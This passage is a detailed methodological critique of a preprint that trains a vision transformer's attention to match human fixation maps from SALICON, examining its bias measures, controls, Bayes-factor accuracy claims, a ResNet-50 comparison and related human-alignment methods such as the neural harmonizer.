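The third tendency can be measured without outlines. Knights calculated the entropy of each map, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of attention on pixel *i*. Lower values mean more concentrated attention, and an even map of 224 by 224 pixels would have the maximum entropy, 15.61 bits.

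The next table gives the three biases. The last two columns, which are not in the preprint, are calculated from Knights's figures by dividing each model's change from the baseline by the baseline's distance from people.

| Bias | People | Baseline | Shuffled control | Tuned model | Gap closed by control | Gap closed by tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate minus inanimate density | .077 | .021 | .025 | .029 | 7% | 14% |
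| Small minus large density | .030 | −.007 | −.0004 | .009 | 18% | 43% |
| Entropy in bits | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 | 3% | 10% |

Both the tuned model and the control moved in the human direction on all three measures. The control moved about half as far as the tuned model on animacy, 41% as far on size and 28% as far on entropy. The animacy figure is rough because it divides .004 by .008, both of which are rounded. A good part of each "human bias" therefore appeared in a model whose training maps were unrelated to the images they were paired with.

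The entropy change is small enough to be hard to see. Attention spread evenly over about 87% of the picture, and zero elsewhere, would have the same entropy as the baseline's maps. The equivalent area is about 85% for the tuned model and 65% for the human maps. Knights rescales each rollout map so that its dimmest point becomes zero. This adds contrast, so the model's real weights are more even than these figures suggest.

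### Why the large effect sizes mislead

Knights reports much stronger results, with effects that are large by the usual conventions. The tuned model attended more to animate things than the baseline did (d = 0.78) or the control did (d = 0.83). For small objects, the effect sizes were 1.12 and 1.41.

These comparisons use raw densities, however. Attention to animate things rose from .33 to .36, but attention to inanimate things rose by the same amount, from .30 to .33, so the first rise isn't evidence of a shift in preference toward animate things. Attention to small objects rose by .04 and attention to large ones by .02, so the preference did shift toward small objects, but only by .02, half of their total gain.

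The effect sizes are also a poor guide to how much changed. On small objects, the tuned model was about .04 above the baseline and only .02 above the control, but the second comparison has the larger d. In a paired comparison, d is the average difference divided by how much that difference varies between photographs, so a small shift that happens on nearly every photograph gives a very large d.

A preference for living things would show up in the gap between the two densities. The effect size for that gap was 0.16 in the baseline model, 0.17 in the control, 0.18 in the tuned model and 0.29 in people. To claim that training amplified the preference, Knights would need to test whether the gap grew between models, and the preprint has no such test for animacy or for size. The result might well be significant, given thousands of photographs and very similar maps, but the change would still be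 small, from .021 to .029.

The raw densities do show that weight moved from the unlabelled background onto objects, since all four rose from the baseline to the control and again from the control to the tuned model. Going by the rounded densities, the tuned model closed between a quarter and two-fifths of the gap between the baseline and people, depending on the kind of object, and the control closed less than a fifth. People also tend to look at objects rather than the space around them, and the matched maps made a clearer difference to this tendency than to attention to animals specifically.

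### Do people really prefer small objects?

The reversal on object size is Knights's main evidence that the model acquired a human tendency, so it matters what is being measured. In COCO, an object is small if it covers fewer than 1,024 pixels (32 by 32) of the original photograph, and large if it covers at least 9,216 (96 by 96). SALICON's original 10,000 photographs are 640 by 480 pixels, so shrinking one to 224 by 224 leaves a small object with at most 167 pixels.

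A single ViT patch has 256 pixels. The model's map has one number per patch, smoothed to fill the picture, so it can't distinguish a cup from the fingers around it. The human maps are about as blurry. Knights therefore measures attention to the area around small objects, and if small things in COCO photographs tend to lie near people's hands and faces, a model that attends more to people will also appear to attend more to small things.

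Density is also biased against large objects. If a person fills 10,000 pixels of the shrunken picture and attracts 30% of all attention, mostly to the face, the person's density is .30. A cup that fills 160 pixels and attracts 0.6% of the attention has a density of .375. By this measure, the cup is preferred even though the person got fifty times as much attention.

Jiang and colleagues, who made SALICON, ranked its objects by the highest value of the human map inside each object's outline, because that measure doesn't scale with size. They got the opposite result, with small objects mostly less salient, except for things people were using, such as surfboards and tennis rackets. The most salient categories included animals, food and trains, which appear relatively large. So whether the people in this dataset favoured small objects depends on how salience is measured.

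Mouse tracking may add to the effect. On the 700 photographs with both mouse-tracking and eye-tracking data, Tavakoli and colleagues found that mouse users gave more attention than eye-tracked viewers to things people can taste, smell, touch or operate by hand, many of which are small.

The baseline's opposite tendency, which Knights calls anti-human, amounts to a difference of .007 between densities of about .27, or roughly 3%. Training on mismatched maps was enough to remove this tendency.

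### The circularity objection

Knights raises the most serious objection in the preprint. The student was trained on human fixation maps, which favour living things, favour small objects by the density measure, and are fairly concentrated. A student that copies these maps will show all three tendencies even if it has nothing else in common with human vision.

One of Knights's two replies is that the biases are emergent, because the training did not target them. L_KL compares two maps pixel by pixel and contains no term for animals or object size.

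This is true of the formula, but it doesn't answer the objection. If the student reduced L_KL to zero, its maps would be identical to the human ones and so would have all the same statistics. Jiang and colleagues' ranking shows that the preference for animals was already in the targets, so a student that gets closer to the targets should pick up some of it without any separate cause.

Knights considers the other reply more decisive. The baseline favoured large objects and the tuned model favours small ones, and Knights finds it hard to see how absorbing a distribution could reverse the size preference.

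Simple copying can produce it, as a little arithmetic shows. Take the baseline's map for each photograph and mix it with the human map for the same photograph, 81 parts to 19. Density adds up in proportion, so the size preference of the mixture is

.81 × (−.007) + .19 × .030 ≈ 0

Adding any more of the human map makes the result positive. Mixing two pictures requires no knowledge of objects, yet it turns an "anti-human" preference into a human one because zero lies between −.007 and .030, and a change that crosses zero is no harder to produce than one of the same size that doesn't.

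No single mixture matches the tuned model, though. Matching its size preference would take 43% of the human map, while matching its animacy preference would take only 14%. The control has the same imbalance, 18% against 7%, so at least part of the cause must be the general layout of fixation maps rather than what any particular photograph shows.

Knights concludes that training produced "genuine representational change". That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the preprint, where Knights argues that attention can be aligned independently of feature representations and uses half of the loss to keep the class token's representation from changing. The patch tokens in the middle layers may well have changed, but attention densities can't show whether they did.

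A better test would use pictures that elicit a known bias in people but resemble nothing in the training data, so that copying wouldn't help. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) took this approach with networks trained to predict human fixations. On artificial displays such as pop-out arrays, the networks differed significantly from people. Knights tested the biases only on SALICON photographs, with the same kinds of picture and human data as in training.

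### What the shuffled control rules out

Shuffling breaks the link between each picture and its map but keeps what the maps have in common, especially their centre bias. Suppose again that pictures have three patches, and that half of the fixation maps are (.7, .2, .1) and the other half (.1, .2, .7). A control that gets these at random can't predict which one it will get. If the divergence takes the human map as its reference, as Knights's evaluation measure does, the best single answer is the average, (.4, .2, .4). Over 10,000 photographs, the control likewise does best by matching its attention to the average fixation map, which is bright in the middle and dark at the edges.

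The control measures the combined gain from extra training and the average map. The tuned model outperforms the control, which is evidence that it learned something about individual pictures from matching maps. Without the control, centre bias could have explained the whole improvement.

The comparison is valid only if both models moved equally far toward the average map, and they may not have. Mismatched maps give a noisier signal, and the stopping rule depends on steady improvement, so the control could have stopped training much earlier. Knights doesn't report how long either model trained. If the control stopped early, some of the tuned model's lead comes from centre bias. One of Knights's illustrations shows attention moving from the edges of a photograph "toward central semantically relevant features", which could reflect either centre bias or attention to relevant content.

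Shuffled AUC, which discounts centre bias, would settle much of this, but Knights doesn't report it or compare the models with a plain average fixation map. Such a map might match the human data better than the tuned model does. In the experiment by Christian and colleagues, an average map matched human data better than all four captioning models did on the Describe task.

Knights attributes the lead over the control to the "structured, semantic content of the fixation signal". But the lead doesn't show that the useful content is semantic, because contrast and edges also vary from picture to picture and predict where people look. A student that had learned to attend to sharp edges would beat the shuffled control without learning anything about what the objects are. To separate the two explanations, Knights would need another control, trained on maps from an edge detector or a simple saliency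 model such as GBVS. If this control gained as much agreement as the tuned model, the human data would have added little.

### One dataset and one training run

Fixation datasets differ more than one might expect. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025), in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, trained fixation-predicting models on five large eye-tracking datasets. They measured performance as information gain, which compares, on a logarithmic scale, the probability a model gives to the places people fixated with the probability a centre map gives them. They made each photograph's centre map from the fixations on all the other photographs. A gain of one bit per fixation means the model gives the fixated places twice the probability that the centre map does.

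Models trained on one dataset lost more than 40% of their information gain when tested on another. Training on four datasets and testing on the fifth still left 58% of that loss. Most of the remaining loss came from simple differences between the datasets. Kümmerer and colleagues recovered 76% of it by adjusting fewer than 20 parameters for the new dataset, such as the strength of the centre bias and the spread of fixations around objects.

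SALICON is unusual even among these. In an appendix to *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025), Kümmerer and colleagues applied a model trained only on the five eye-tracking datasets to SALICON. With average settings, the model scored −0.03 bits per fixation, slightly worse than the centre map alone. After they adjusted the few layout parameters, it reached 0.26, compared with 0.31 for a model trained on SALICON itself. They suggest that the cause is SALICON's very different set-up, which recorded mouse movements from online workers instead of eye movements in a laboratory.

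On SALICON, the best of these models assigned the fixated places only about 1.24 times the probability that the centre map did. On the eye-tracking datasets, the comparable model averaged 1.03 bits over the centre map, or about twice the probability. SALICON's maps depend less on what is in the picture, or are noisier, or probably both. Tavakoli and colleagues compared one participant with everyone else on the same photographs, using shuffled AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Eye-tracked viewers scored 0.76 and online mouse users 0.61.

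This means that the average map was a large part of what there was to learn in Knights's experiment, and that the tuned model's gains may not carry over to eye movements. Knights argues instead that success with imprecise mouse data strengthens the conclusion, and that real eye tracking would give larger gains. Cleaner targets might teach the model more. But Knights also evaluated the model on mouse data, so it isn't known whether the tuned model agrees any better with where people's eyes go. COCO-Freeview, one of the datasets that Kümmerer and colleagues used, has eye tracking for COCO photographs and would be an obvious dataset to test this on.

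Knights also doesn't specify which images were used to decide when to stop training, describing them only as a held-out validation subset. The final scores come from the full validation set of 5,000 images. If the subset came from that set, Knights chose the final version of the model using some of the same images later used to score it. This would probably inflate the scores only a little, because there were a limited number of checkpoints to choose from.

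A larger gap is that Knights describes only one tuned model and one control. The p-values are calculated across photographs, so they support the claim that these two models would differ on more photographs of the same kind. They don't show whether a second pair, trained with a different shuffle and a different order of batches, would differ by the same amount. That could matter a good deal for a difference as small as the one in animacy preference (.029 against .025). Repeating the whole procedure five or ten times would show how much the difference varies, and the computation seems manageable, since Knights trained all the models on Apple hardware.

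### Why the student stopped short of people

Knights thinks the remaining gap between ViTs and people comes from the architecture, because people attend to one place at a time and a ViT doesn't. On this view, closing the gap would probably require a model with recurrence, which feeds its output back in as input and can change its priorities over time.

That may be right for visual search, where the order of looking matters. It doesn't explain the gap in these measurements, because a fixation map adds up where everyone looked during the whole viewing time, without recording the order. To match the map, a model has to give each place the right weight, which a parallel model can do.

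Kümmerer and colleagues' own model, for example, takes features from two pretrained image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2 (a vision transformer), and passes them to a small network of 26,460 parameters that turns them into a map. The model does no serial processing. Averaged over the five eye-tracking datasets, it predicted a person's fixations about as well as other viewers' fixations did (1.03 bits for the model, 1.00 for the other viewers).

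That model uses the encoders' features to predict where people look, without changing the encoders' own attention. Knights tried something harder, training the ViT's internal attention weights to match the human map while keeping the class token unchanged. The two penalties conflict whenever the class token depends on patches that people ignore. How closely the student matches the human map then depends partly on λ, so we can't tell from a single run at λ = 1 whether the architecture or the loss limits the match.

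## Does the retrained model still classify images as accurately?

Knights compared the tuned ViT with the original on three sets of test images and found no sign that accuracy had changed. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, any loss is probably no more than a few tenths of a percentage point. But the statistics in the preprint make the evidence look stronger than it is, and the training method allowed little change in accuracy in either direction.

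### Three tests and three Bayes factors

The ImageNet test used all 50,000 validation images. For ImageNet-C, Knights took 5,000 of those images and applied each of the 15 kinds of damage at the highest severity, making 75,000 damaged copies. The ObjectNet test used about 18,500 images. Some ObjectNet categories match several ImageNet classes, so Knights accepted any matching label as correct.

The text of the preprint doesn't list the accuracies. Instead, Knights reports a Bayes factor for "no difference" on each test: 222 for ImageNet, 242.8 for ImageNet-C and 89 for ObjectNet. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data:

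BF₀₁ = P(data | no difference) / P(data | some difference)

A value of 222 means the results are 222 times as probable if the two models are equally accurate as they are if the models differ. On the scale Knights uses, values from 30 to 100 are "very strong" evidence and values over 100 are "decisive".

Knights had good reason to avoid an ordinary significance test. With this many images, such a test can detect a difference too small to matter, and a non-significant result doesn't by itself show that two models are equally accurate.

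"Some difference" is too vague to predict anything, so the calculation also needs a prior, which states how large the difference would probably be if there were one. Knights used the Jeffreys–Zellner–Siow prior, which applies to the standardised effect size, the average difference between the models divided by how much that difference varies from image to image. The prior is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with long tails, centred on zero. Its width, r, is the effect size that a real difference has a 50% chance of exceeding.

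### The number of images sets a ceiling

A Bayes factor for equality can't be arbitrarily large. *The Pearson Bayes factor* (2020) includes an approximation that needs only the number of observations, n, and the t-value, which is the average difference divided by its standard error:

BF₀₁ ≈ √(n · (1 + t²/ν)⁻ⁿ)

Here ν is the degrees of freedom, n − 1 for paired data. When n is large, (1 + t²/ν)⁻ⁿ is almost exactly exp(−t²), so the formula simplifies to

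BF₀₁ ≈ √n · exp(−t²/2)

The exponential is never more than 1, so the Bayes factor can't exceed √n. For 50,000 images that limit is about 224, and two models with identical accuracy would reach it. The same two models would get about 95 with 9,000 images, which counts as "very strong" evidence, and about 105 with 11,000, which counts as "decisive". Harold Jeffreys pointed out this dependence on √n in a 1938 article, according to *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*.

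The ceiling also depends on the width of the prior, r. For large samples, the exact formula, which appears in an appendix to *Conditional equivalence testing*, gives about 1.25 · r times the result of the simple one. Jeffreys chose a width of 1, as *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* explains, which raises the ceiling for 50,000 images to 280.

The next table gives the t-values that would produce Knights's Bayes factors. The ceilings and t-values come from the two formulas, not from the preprint.

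| Test | Number of observations | Reported Bayes factor | Ceiling and t, simple formula | Ceiling and t, width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 222 | 224, t = 0.12 | 280, t = 0.68 |
| ImageNet-C, counting images | 5,000 | 242.8 | 71, impossible | 89, impossible |
| ImageNet-C, counting damaged copies | 75,000 | 242.8 | 274, t = 0.49 | 343, t = 0.83 |
| ObjectNet | about 18,500 | 89 | 136, t = 0.92 | 170, t = 1.14 |

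Whichever version of the formula Knights used, every t-value is well below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. So the two models' accuracies were very close on all three tests.

Knights doesn't state the width, but it can't have been the common default of 0.707, at least for ImageNet, because the ceiling would then be 198. On a large test, doubling the width doubles the Bayes factor without any change in the data. Knights reports no check for this effect, whereas *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, a study from another field, calculates every Bayes factor with the default width and again with widths of 1 and 1.41.

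The Bayes factor for ImageNet-C, 242.8, is far above the maximum possible for 5,000 images, so Knights probably counted the 75,000 damaged copies as independent observations. The fifteen copies of each image are not independent. If tuning makes the model worse at recognising the dog in one photograph, several copies of that photograph may change from right to wrong together. The effective number of observations is somewhere between 5,000 and 75,000. If it were 5,000, the Bayes factor would be at most 71 by the simple formula. The evidence would then be labelled "very strong" rather than "decisive", but the conclusion would change little.

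### How small a loss could the tests detect?

How much accuracy the tuned model could have lost without anyone noticing depends on how many images went from being classified correctly to incorrectly, or the reverse. Knights doesn't report this number, so the calculation has to assume one.

Suppose retraining changed whether the model classified an image correctly for 2% of the ImageNet images, or 1,000 images. If 500 went from wrong to right and 500 from right to wrong, accuracy would stay the same. By chance alone, the difference in size between the two groups would vary with a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32 images. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 62 images, which is 0.12 percentage points of accuracy.

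If a share q of n images changes, the margin is about 1.96 · √(q/n). The table shows this margin in percentage points for three values of q.

| Share of images that change | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C, copies change independently | ImageNet-C, copies change together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

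The ImageNet result is strong by this standard. If one model is right and the other wrong on 2% of images, a t-value of 0.12 corresponds to a net change of about 4 images out of 50,000, and a t-value of 0.68 to about 22. Even with the margin of error added, any loss is below 0.2 points, which is too small to matter for most purposes.

The ObjectNet result is compatible with a larger change in accuracy. If 5% of its images switched between correct and incorrect, a t-value of 0.92 would mean a difference of about 0.15 points, and with a margin of error of 0.32 points, the true loss could be nearly half a point. The difference could equally have been a gain, because the Bayes factor depends on t² and so doesn't show the direction. The ImageNet-C figure pools 15 kinds of damage, so a gain on noisy pictures could offset a loss on blurred ones.

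A Bayes factor can favour no difference even when an interval would show a small loss. If the tuned model had lost 0.13 points on ImageNet, with 2% of images changing, the t-value would be about 2 and the loss would be significant in an ordinary test (p = 0.046). Yet the simple formula would give a Bayes factor of 30 in favour of no difference, which just reaches "very strong". Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

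The conflict arises because enormous differences are likely under the prior. Suppose each image scores +1 if only the tuned model gets it right, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 otherwise. If accuracy changes by a share m, at least that share of the scores must be non-zero, so their variance is at least m − m². The effect size is the average score divided by the standard deviation, so it can reach 1 only if m² is at least m − m². That requires m to be at least 0.5, a change in accuracy of 50 percentage points.

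With a width of 1, then, the "some difference" hypothesis puts half of its probability on accuracy changes of 50 percentage points or more. Gentle fine-tuning was never likely to do that, so "no difference" won an easy contest. A more realistic alternative might be a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a point. If 2% of images change, the standard error is 0.063 points, and a tie gives a Bayes factor of

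√(1 + (0.5 / 0.063)²) ≈ 8

The same data would then count as "moderate" evidence for exact equality. The figure of 222 mostly reflects a comparison with very large changes. A large loss would be no more likely, since the margin is still 0.12 points.

Since Knights claims that alignment does not reduce accuracy, a non-inferiority test would fit better. The researcher decides in advance on the largest acceptable loss, say half a percentage point, and tests whether the data rule out anything worse. The retrained model would very probably pass on ImageNet but might not on ObjectNet, depending on how many predictions changed there.

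### Why accuracy had little room to change

The retrained model is about as accurate as the original largely because training penalised changes to the class token's final vector and kept the classifier and feed-forward sublayers frozen. Knights also chose a low learning rate, 0.00001, to keep the weights near their pretrained values.

These safeguards limit gains in accuracy as well as losses. The distillation loss doesn't use correct labels, so where the original model mistakes a wolf for a husky, the loss penalizes the tuned model for moving away from that mistake. If attending to the right places did help recognition, the benefit would have been hard to detect in this experiment.

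The accuracy tests are still informative, because the distillation loss applied only to undamaged SALICON photographs. These mostly show everyday scenes with several objects, whereas an ImageNet picture usually has one main subject. A tuned model could match the original's class token on the training photographs but differ from it on fogged or pixelated ones. The ImageNet-C and ObjectNet results are evidence that any such differences were too small to change overall accuracy.

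Knights's Bayes factors compare the tuned model with the baseline but not with the shuffled control, which had the same safeguards. They therefore don't show that the human attention maps helped preserve accuracy. The control probably kept its accuracy too, and if it did, the safeguards explain the result rather than the human maps.

### What "no cost" leaves open

Tuning closed only a small part of the gap between the model's attention and people's, so the accuracy tests measure the effect of a small change in attention. A larger change could affect accuracy quite differently.

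Repeating the training with λ at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 would help to answer this. Each run would give one point on a graph of accuracy against agreement with the human maps. If accuracy stayed level as agreement rose, "no cost" would be a reasonable description. If accuracy stayed level up to λ = 1 and then fell steeply, the current result would only mean that Knights had stopped before accuracy began to fall. The accuracy results may not carry over to the larger gains that Knights expects from real eye tracking.

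Knights also tested only classification, and acknowledges in its discussion that its claim is limited to that task. This limitation matters because object detectors, which draw a box around each object, and segmentation models, which label every pixel, usually need the patch tokens to keep track of what is where. The distillation loss protects only the class token, so training could have altered the patch tokens in ways that leave ImageNet accuracy intact but harm detection and segmentation. Knights did not test transfer, in which the model learns a new task from a modest number of examples.

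Sundaram, Fu and colleagues used broader tests of human-aligned models, including segmentation and depth estimation, in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* They fine-tuned pretrained models on human judgments of which images look alike, and report that the tuned models outperformed the originals on many tasks. We can't infer from this how Knights's model would perform, because similarity judgments are different data from fixations. But running the same tests on it would show whether its patch tokens are still as useful as before.

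### The ResNet-50 comparison

When Knights tried an adapted version of the procedure on a ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the average correlation with the human maps fell from .39 to .11. Knights concludes that the ViT is "uniquely suited" to this kind of training because self-attention keeps the choice of where to look in separate, adjustable weights. In a CNN, the same filters that detect features also determine which places matter, so Knights argues that changing one is likely to damage the other.

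That may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. If a CNN had to trade accuracy for alignment, we'd expect its alignment to rise as its accuracy fell. Instead, the training made the ResNet-50's alignment much worse, which could be due to the way Knights adapted the procedure.

The two versions differed in several ways:

| | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Map compared with fixations | Attention rollout | Grad-CAM |
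| Layers trained | Self-attention in all 12 layers | The last convolutional block |
| Share of parameters trained | 32.7% | About 59% (from the standard architecture) |
| λ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |

The choice of map probably matters most. A ResNet-50 averages each of its 2,048 final feature maps over the whole picture, and the classifier adds up those averages using different weights for each class. When Grad-CAM is applied to the last convolutional layer, as it usually is, it uses the same weights to add up the feature maps themselves at each location, then drops negative values. The resulting map essentially shows how much each location adds to the class score. To move this map onto a person's face, the network has to move its evidence for the class there too.

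Rollout is much less closely tied than Grad-CAM to the evidence the classifier uses, so a ViT can change its rollout map while the information that reaches the classifier stays nearly the same. Knights therefore gave the ResNet-50 a harder task than the ViT. The task was harder still because the regions people attend to can differ from those useful for classification. People in SALICON often attended to faces, but ImageNet has hardly any classes for people, and a Grad-CAM map for "surfboard", for example, shouldn't be brightest on the surfer's face.

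The trained layers aren't equivalent either. The last block of a ResNet-50 produces the features the classifier uses, so training it altered the kind of object knowledge that Knights had tried to protect in the ViT by freezing the feed-forward sublayers.

The ResNet-50's drop in accuracy may also have come from batch normalisation, which rescales the model's features using averages collected during training. Unless the programmer switches this off, those averages keep updating during fine-tuning, even in layers whose weights are frozen. With batches of only eight COCO photographs, the updates could disrupt a model trained on ImageNet. A ViT normalises each token separately and has no such averages. Knights doesn't say in the description of the method how the experiment handled this. A run with λ = 0, which removes the fixation maps, would help identify the cause. If accuracy still fell by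 11.6 points, the maps couldn't be responsible.

CNNs can learn from human attention without losing accuracy. In *Teacher-generated spatial-attention labels boost robustness and accuracy of contrastive models*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on SALICON and used it to predict an attention map for every ImageNet image. They then trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet from scratch, with an extra output trained to reproduce these maps from the network's features. Each result below is the average of three runs unless marked otherwise.

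| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | 67.61% |
| Contrastive, with predicted attention maps | 68.23% |
| Contrastive, with SALICON's human maps directly | 66.35% |
| Contrastive, with a human-guided mask on the features | 61.15% (best run) |
| Supervised | 75.91% |
| Supervised, with predicted attention maps | 76.02% |

The contrastive models learned without labels, by matching altered versions of the same picture. Their accuracy scores come from a simple classifier trained on their features. They gained 0.62 points, well outside the variation between runs. The supervised models' gain of 0.11 points is small enough to be variation between runs, so it's best read as no change. On damaged images from ImageNet-C, the contrastive model with attention maps consistently did better than the one without.

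The contrastive model also agreed more closely with people. On a separate set of pictures with real eye-tracking data, its maps had a correlation of 0.48 with the human maps, compared with 0.07 for the baseline. Yao and colleagues trained the extra output in both models, but in the baseline they stopped that training from changing the underlying features. The higher score therefore means that the contrastive model's features held more information about where people look.

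This kind of alignment is easier to achieve than the one Knights wanted, because the extra output plays no part in the network's class decision. The network's features can predict where people look even if that decision depends on something else. So Yao and colleagues don't show that a CNN's Grad-CAM map can move toward human fixations without losing accuracy. But their results do show how much the method matters to accuracy. With the same architecture and human attention data from the same source, the effect ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 6.5.

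Self-attention doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its accuracy either, since ViTs tuned on relevance maps have lost some accuracy on ImageNet. To compare the architectures fairly, Knights would need to use the same kind of map for both, adjust λ until agreement with people had risen equally in both, and then compare their accuracies.

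## What changes if training targets the regions that drive the decision?

Knights moved ViT-B/16's attention without changing its answers much, because attention rollout is only loosely related to them. Other researchers have trained models on maps computed from the output, which estimate how strongly each part of the picture affects the class score. This kind of training can change which images a model classifies correctly. Two methods from 2022 take this approach. The neural harmonizer uses maps of what people consider important, and relevance-map tuning uses outlines of objects.

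### Attention weights and output gradients

If training targets only the attention weights, a model could shift its attention from the grass to the dog while its "dog" score still depends on the grass as much as before. Training on a gradient map prevents this, because the map measures how a small change in each pixel or attention weight would affect the class score. To lower the map's values for the grass, training has to make the score less sensitive to grass, which affects other photographs too.

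Suppose a simple classifier labels a picture "dog" when its score is above 2. The score combines the visible evidence of a dog, d, with the amount of grass, g. The original model relies mostly on grass. Its score is d + 3g, so its gradient is 1 for the dog and 3 for the grass. Training on the gradient map changes these to 3 for the dog and 1 for the grass.

| Photograph | d | g | Original score, d + 3g | Retrained score, 3d + g |
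|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Dog on a beach | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Empty lawn | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog mostly hidden, on a lawn | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

The two models give the same score on the typical photograph. The retrained model is right about the beach and the empty lawn, which the original gets wrong, but it misses the hidden dog, which the original identifies from the grass. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on how many photographs of each kind the test contains.

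Some recent methods still supervise attention directly but tie it more closely to the classes. *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2025) describes a ViT with a separate attention map for each disease. Its training compares these maps with regions marked by experts, encourages the maps for different diseases to differ, and includes an ordinary classification loss. Predictions can change because, unlike in Knights's experiment, no loss term keeps the output close to an earlier model's.

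### Maps of what people consider important

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses human data from an online game called ClickMe for its neural harmonizer. The player marks the parts of an ImageNet photograph that seem important for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and the player's partner, a neural network called VGG16, tries to name the object from them as quickly as possible. Averaging over players gives an importance map, which records how likely people were to mark each pixel. ClickMe has these maps for 196,499 images.

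Unlike a fixation map, an importance map comes from players who have a task, the same one as the classifier. They mostly ignored the surroundings. They marked parts of the face on animals and, on other things, the parts that make the object usable, such as the spade of a shovel. But the maps record what people believe they need, which may not be what their visual system uses. Players could also have learned to mark whatever helped VGG16. Clicktionary, a smaller set of 200 images, avoids this problem because both players are people, and Fel and colleagues consider its maps more reliable.

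### How the harmonizer works

The harmonizer compares each importance map, φ, with the model's gradient map, g(f, x), which gives the sensitivity of the output of model f to each pixel of image x. The full loss is

L = λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g(f, x)))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖ + L_CE(f, x, y) + λ₂ · Σⱼ θⱼ²

L_CE is the usual classification loss, which uses the correct label y, and the last term keeps the model's weights θ small. The first term does the aligning, in three steps:

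1. P produces a series of copies of each map, every one a blurred and shrunken version of the one before. P₁ is the map at full size. Pixel gradients are speckled and human maps are smooth, so the two may match on the smaller copies before they match at full size.
2. z rescales each copy to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Otherwise the loss would depend on the overall size of the gradients, which has nothing to do with where they are largest.
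3. The superscript ⁺ sets every below-average value to zero, so only the regions that matter most to the person or the model count.

For example, suppose a picture has four regions, with model gradients of (0, 1, 1, 6) and human map values of (0, 0, 3, 5). After rescaling and setting negative values to zero, the gradients become (0, 0, 0, 1.71) and the human map becomes (0, 0, .47, 1.41), a distance of about .55. Most of the distance comes from the third region, which people marked but where the model's gradient was small. The model's small gradient on the second region adds nothing to the distance because it was set to zero.

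Fel and colleagues trained a ViT and three CNNs (VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNetB0) this way on the whole ImageNet training set. Images without an importance map contributed only to the classification loss. The harmonizer learns from correct labels rather than from an earlier model's predictions, so it can correct that model's mistakes, which Knights's distillation loss could not.

### Accuracy and human alignment in 84 networks

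Before training anything, Fel and colleagues measured how closely the gradient maps of 84 existing networks matched the human importance maps. They calculated a rank correlation between the two maps for each image, then divided the average by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two random halves of the players. A score of 100% means a network's maps match the human maps as closely as maps from two groups of people match each other.

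DenseNet121 had the highest alignment score, 38%, a correlation of about .25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate of the 84 networks at 85.8%, had an alignment score of 22%, the same as BagNet33, which classifies only 63% of ImageNet images correctly. Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off when they used the Clicktionary maps.

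These scores are low. Importance maps have a centre bias, and the average ClickMe map, used unchanged for every picture, scored higher than half of the networks.

Harmonization raised the ViT's score from 28.7% to 72.6%. Centre bias can't explain this. DenseNet121 beat the average map, so the average map must score below 38%, and the harmonized ViT scored nearly twice that. The harmonized ViT must have learned something about which parts of each particular picture people mark. Knights's experiment has no comparison this clear.

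Harmonization changed the ViT's decisions as well as its maps. In a separate experiment, 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with only some of the most important pixels visible. As more of these pixels appeared, the harmonized ViT's accuracy rose in much the same way as people's, whereas an ordinary ViT needed more of the picture. Some improvement was likely because the harmonized model had been trained to respond to the kind of region people mark, although the loss had no term for partly hidden pictures.

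### Does the trade-off still hold?

Three years later, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) repeated the comparison with hundreds of models from a public library. Alignment with ClickMe rose with accuracy at first, peaked with a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to a picture designed to fool a classifier), and dropped steeply in more accurate models. The ResNet50 captured about half of the variance in the human maps. About 30% of the models matched human accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture, and 1% exceeded it.

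The trade-off therefore still existed in 2025, although the most recent model that Linsley and colleagues single out, EVA-02, dates from 2023. They also looked for features that might explain the trade-off, such as architecture and amount of training data. Some of these predicted alignment among the less accurate models, but none did among the more accurate ones.

Both studies compare models that differ in many ways at once, so they don't show that accuracy itself lowers alignment. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, avoided this problem by training the same CNN on the same pictures and varying only its objective, from purely labeling pictures to purely judging how probable a picture is. Agreement with ClickMe peaked when judging probability had about 30% of the weight, though the training included no human maps.

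The use of gradients may also affect the ranking. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Fel trained networks whose output can't change faster than their input and found a link between this robustness and human-aligned explanations. Adversarial training similarly discourages strong reactions to tiny changes in pixels. A model may therefore score well partly because its gradients are smooth, and not only because it relies on the same features as people.

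### Did the human maps make the ViT more accurate?

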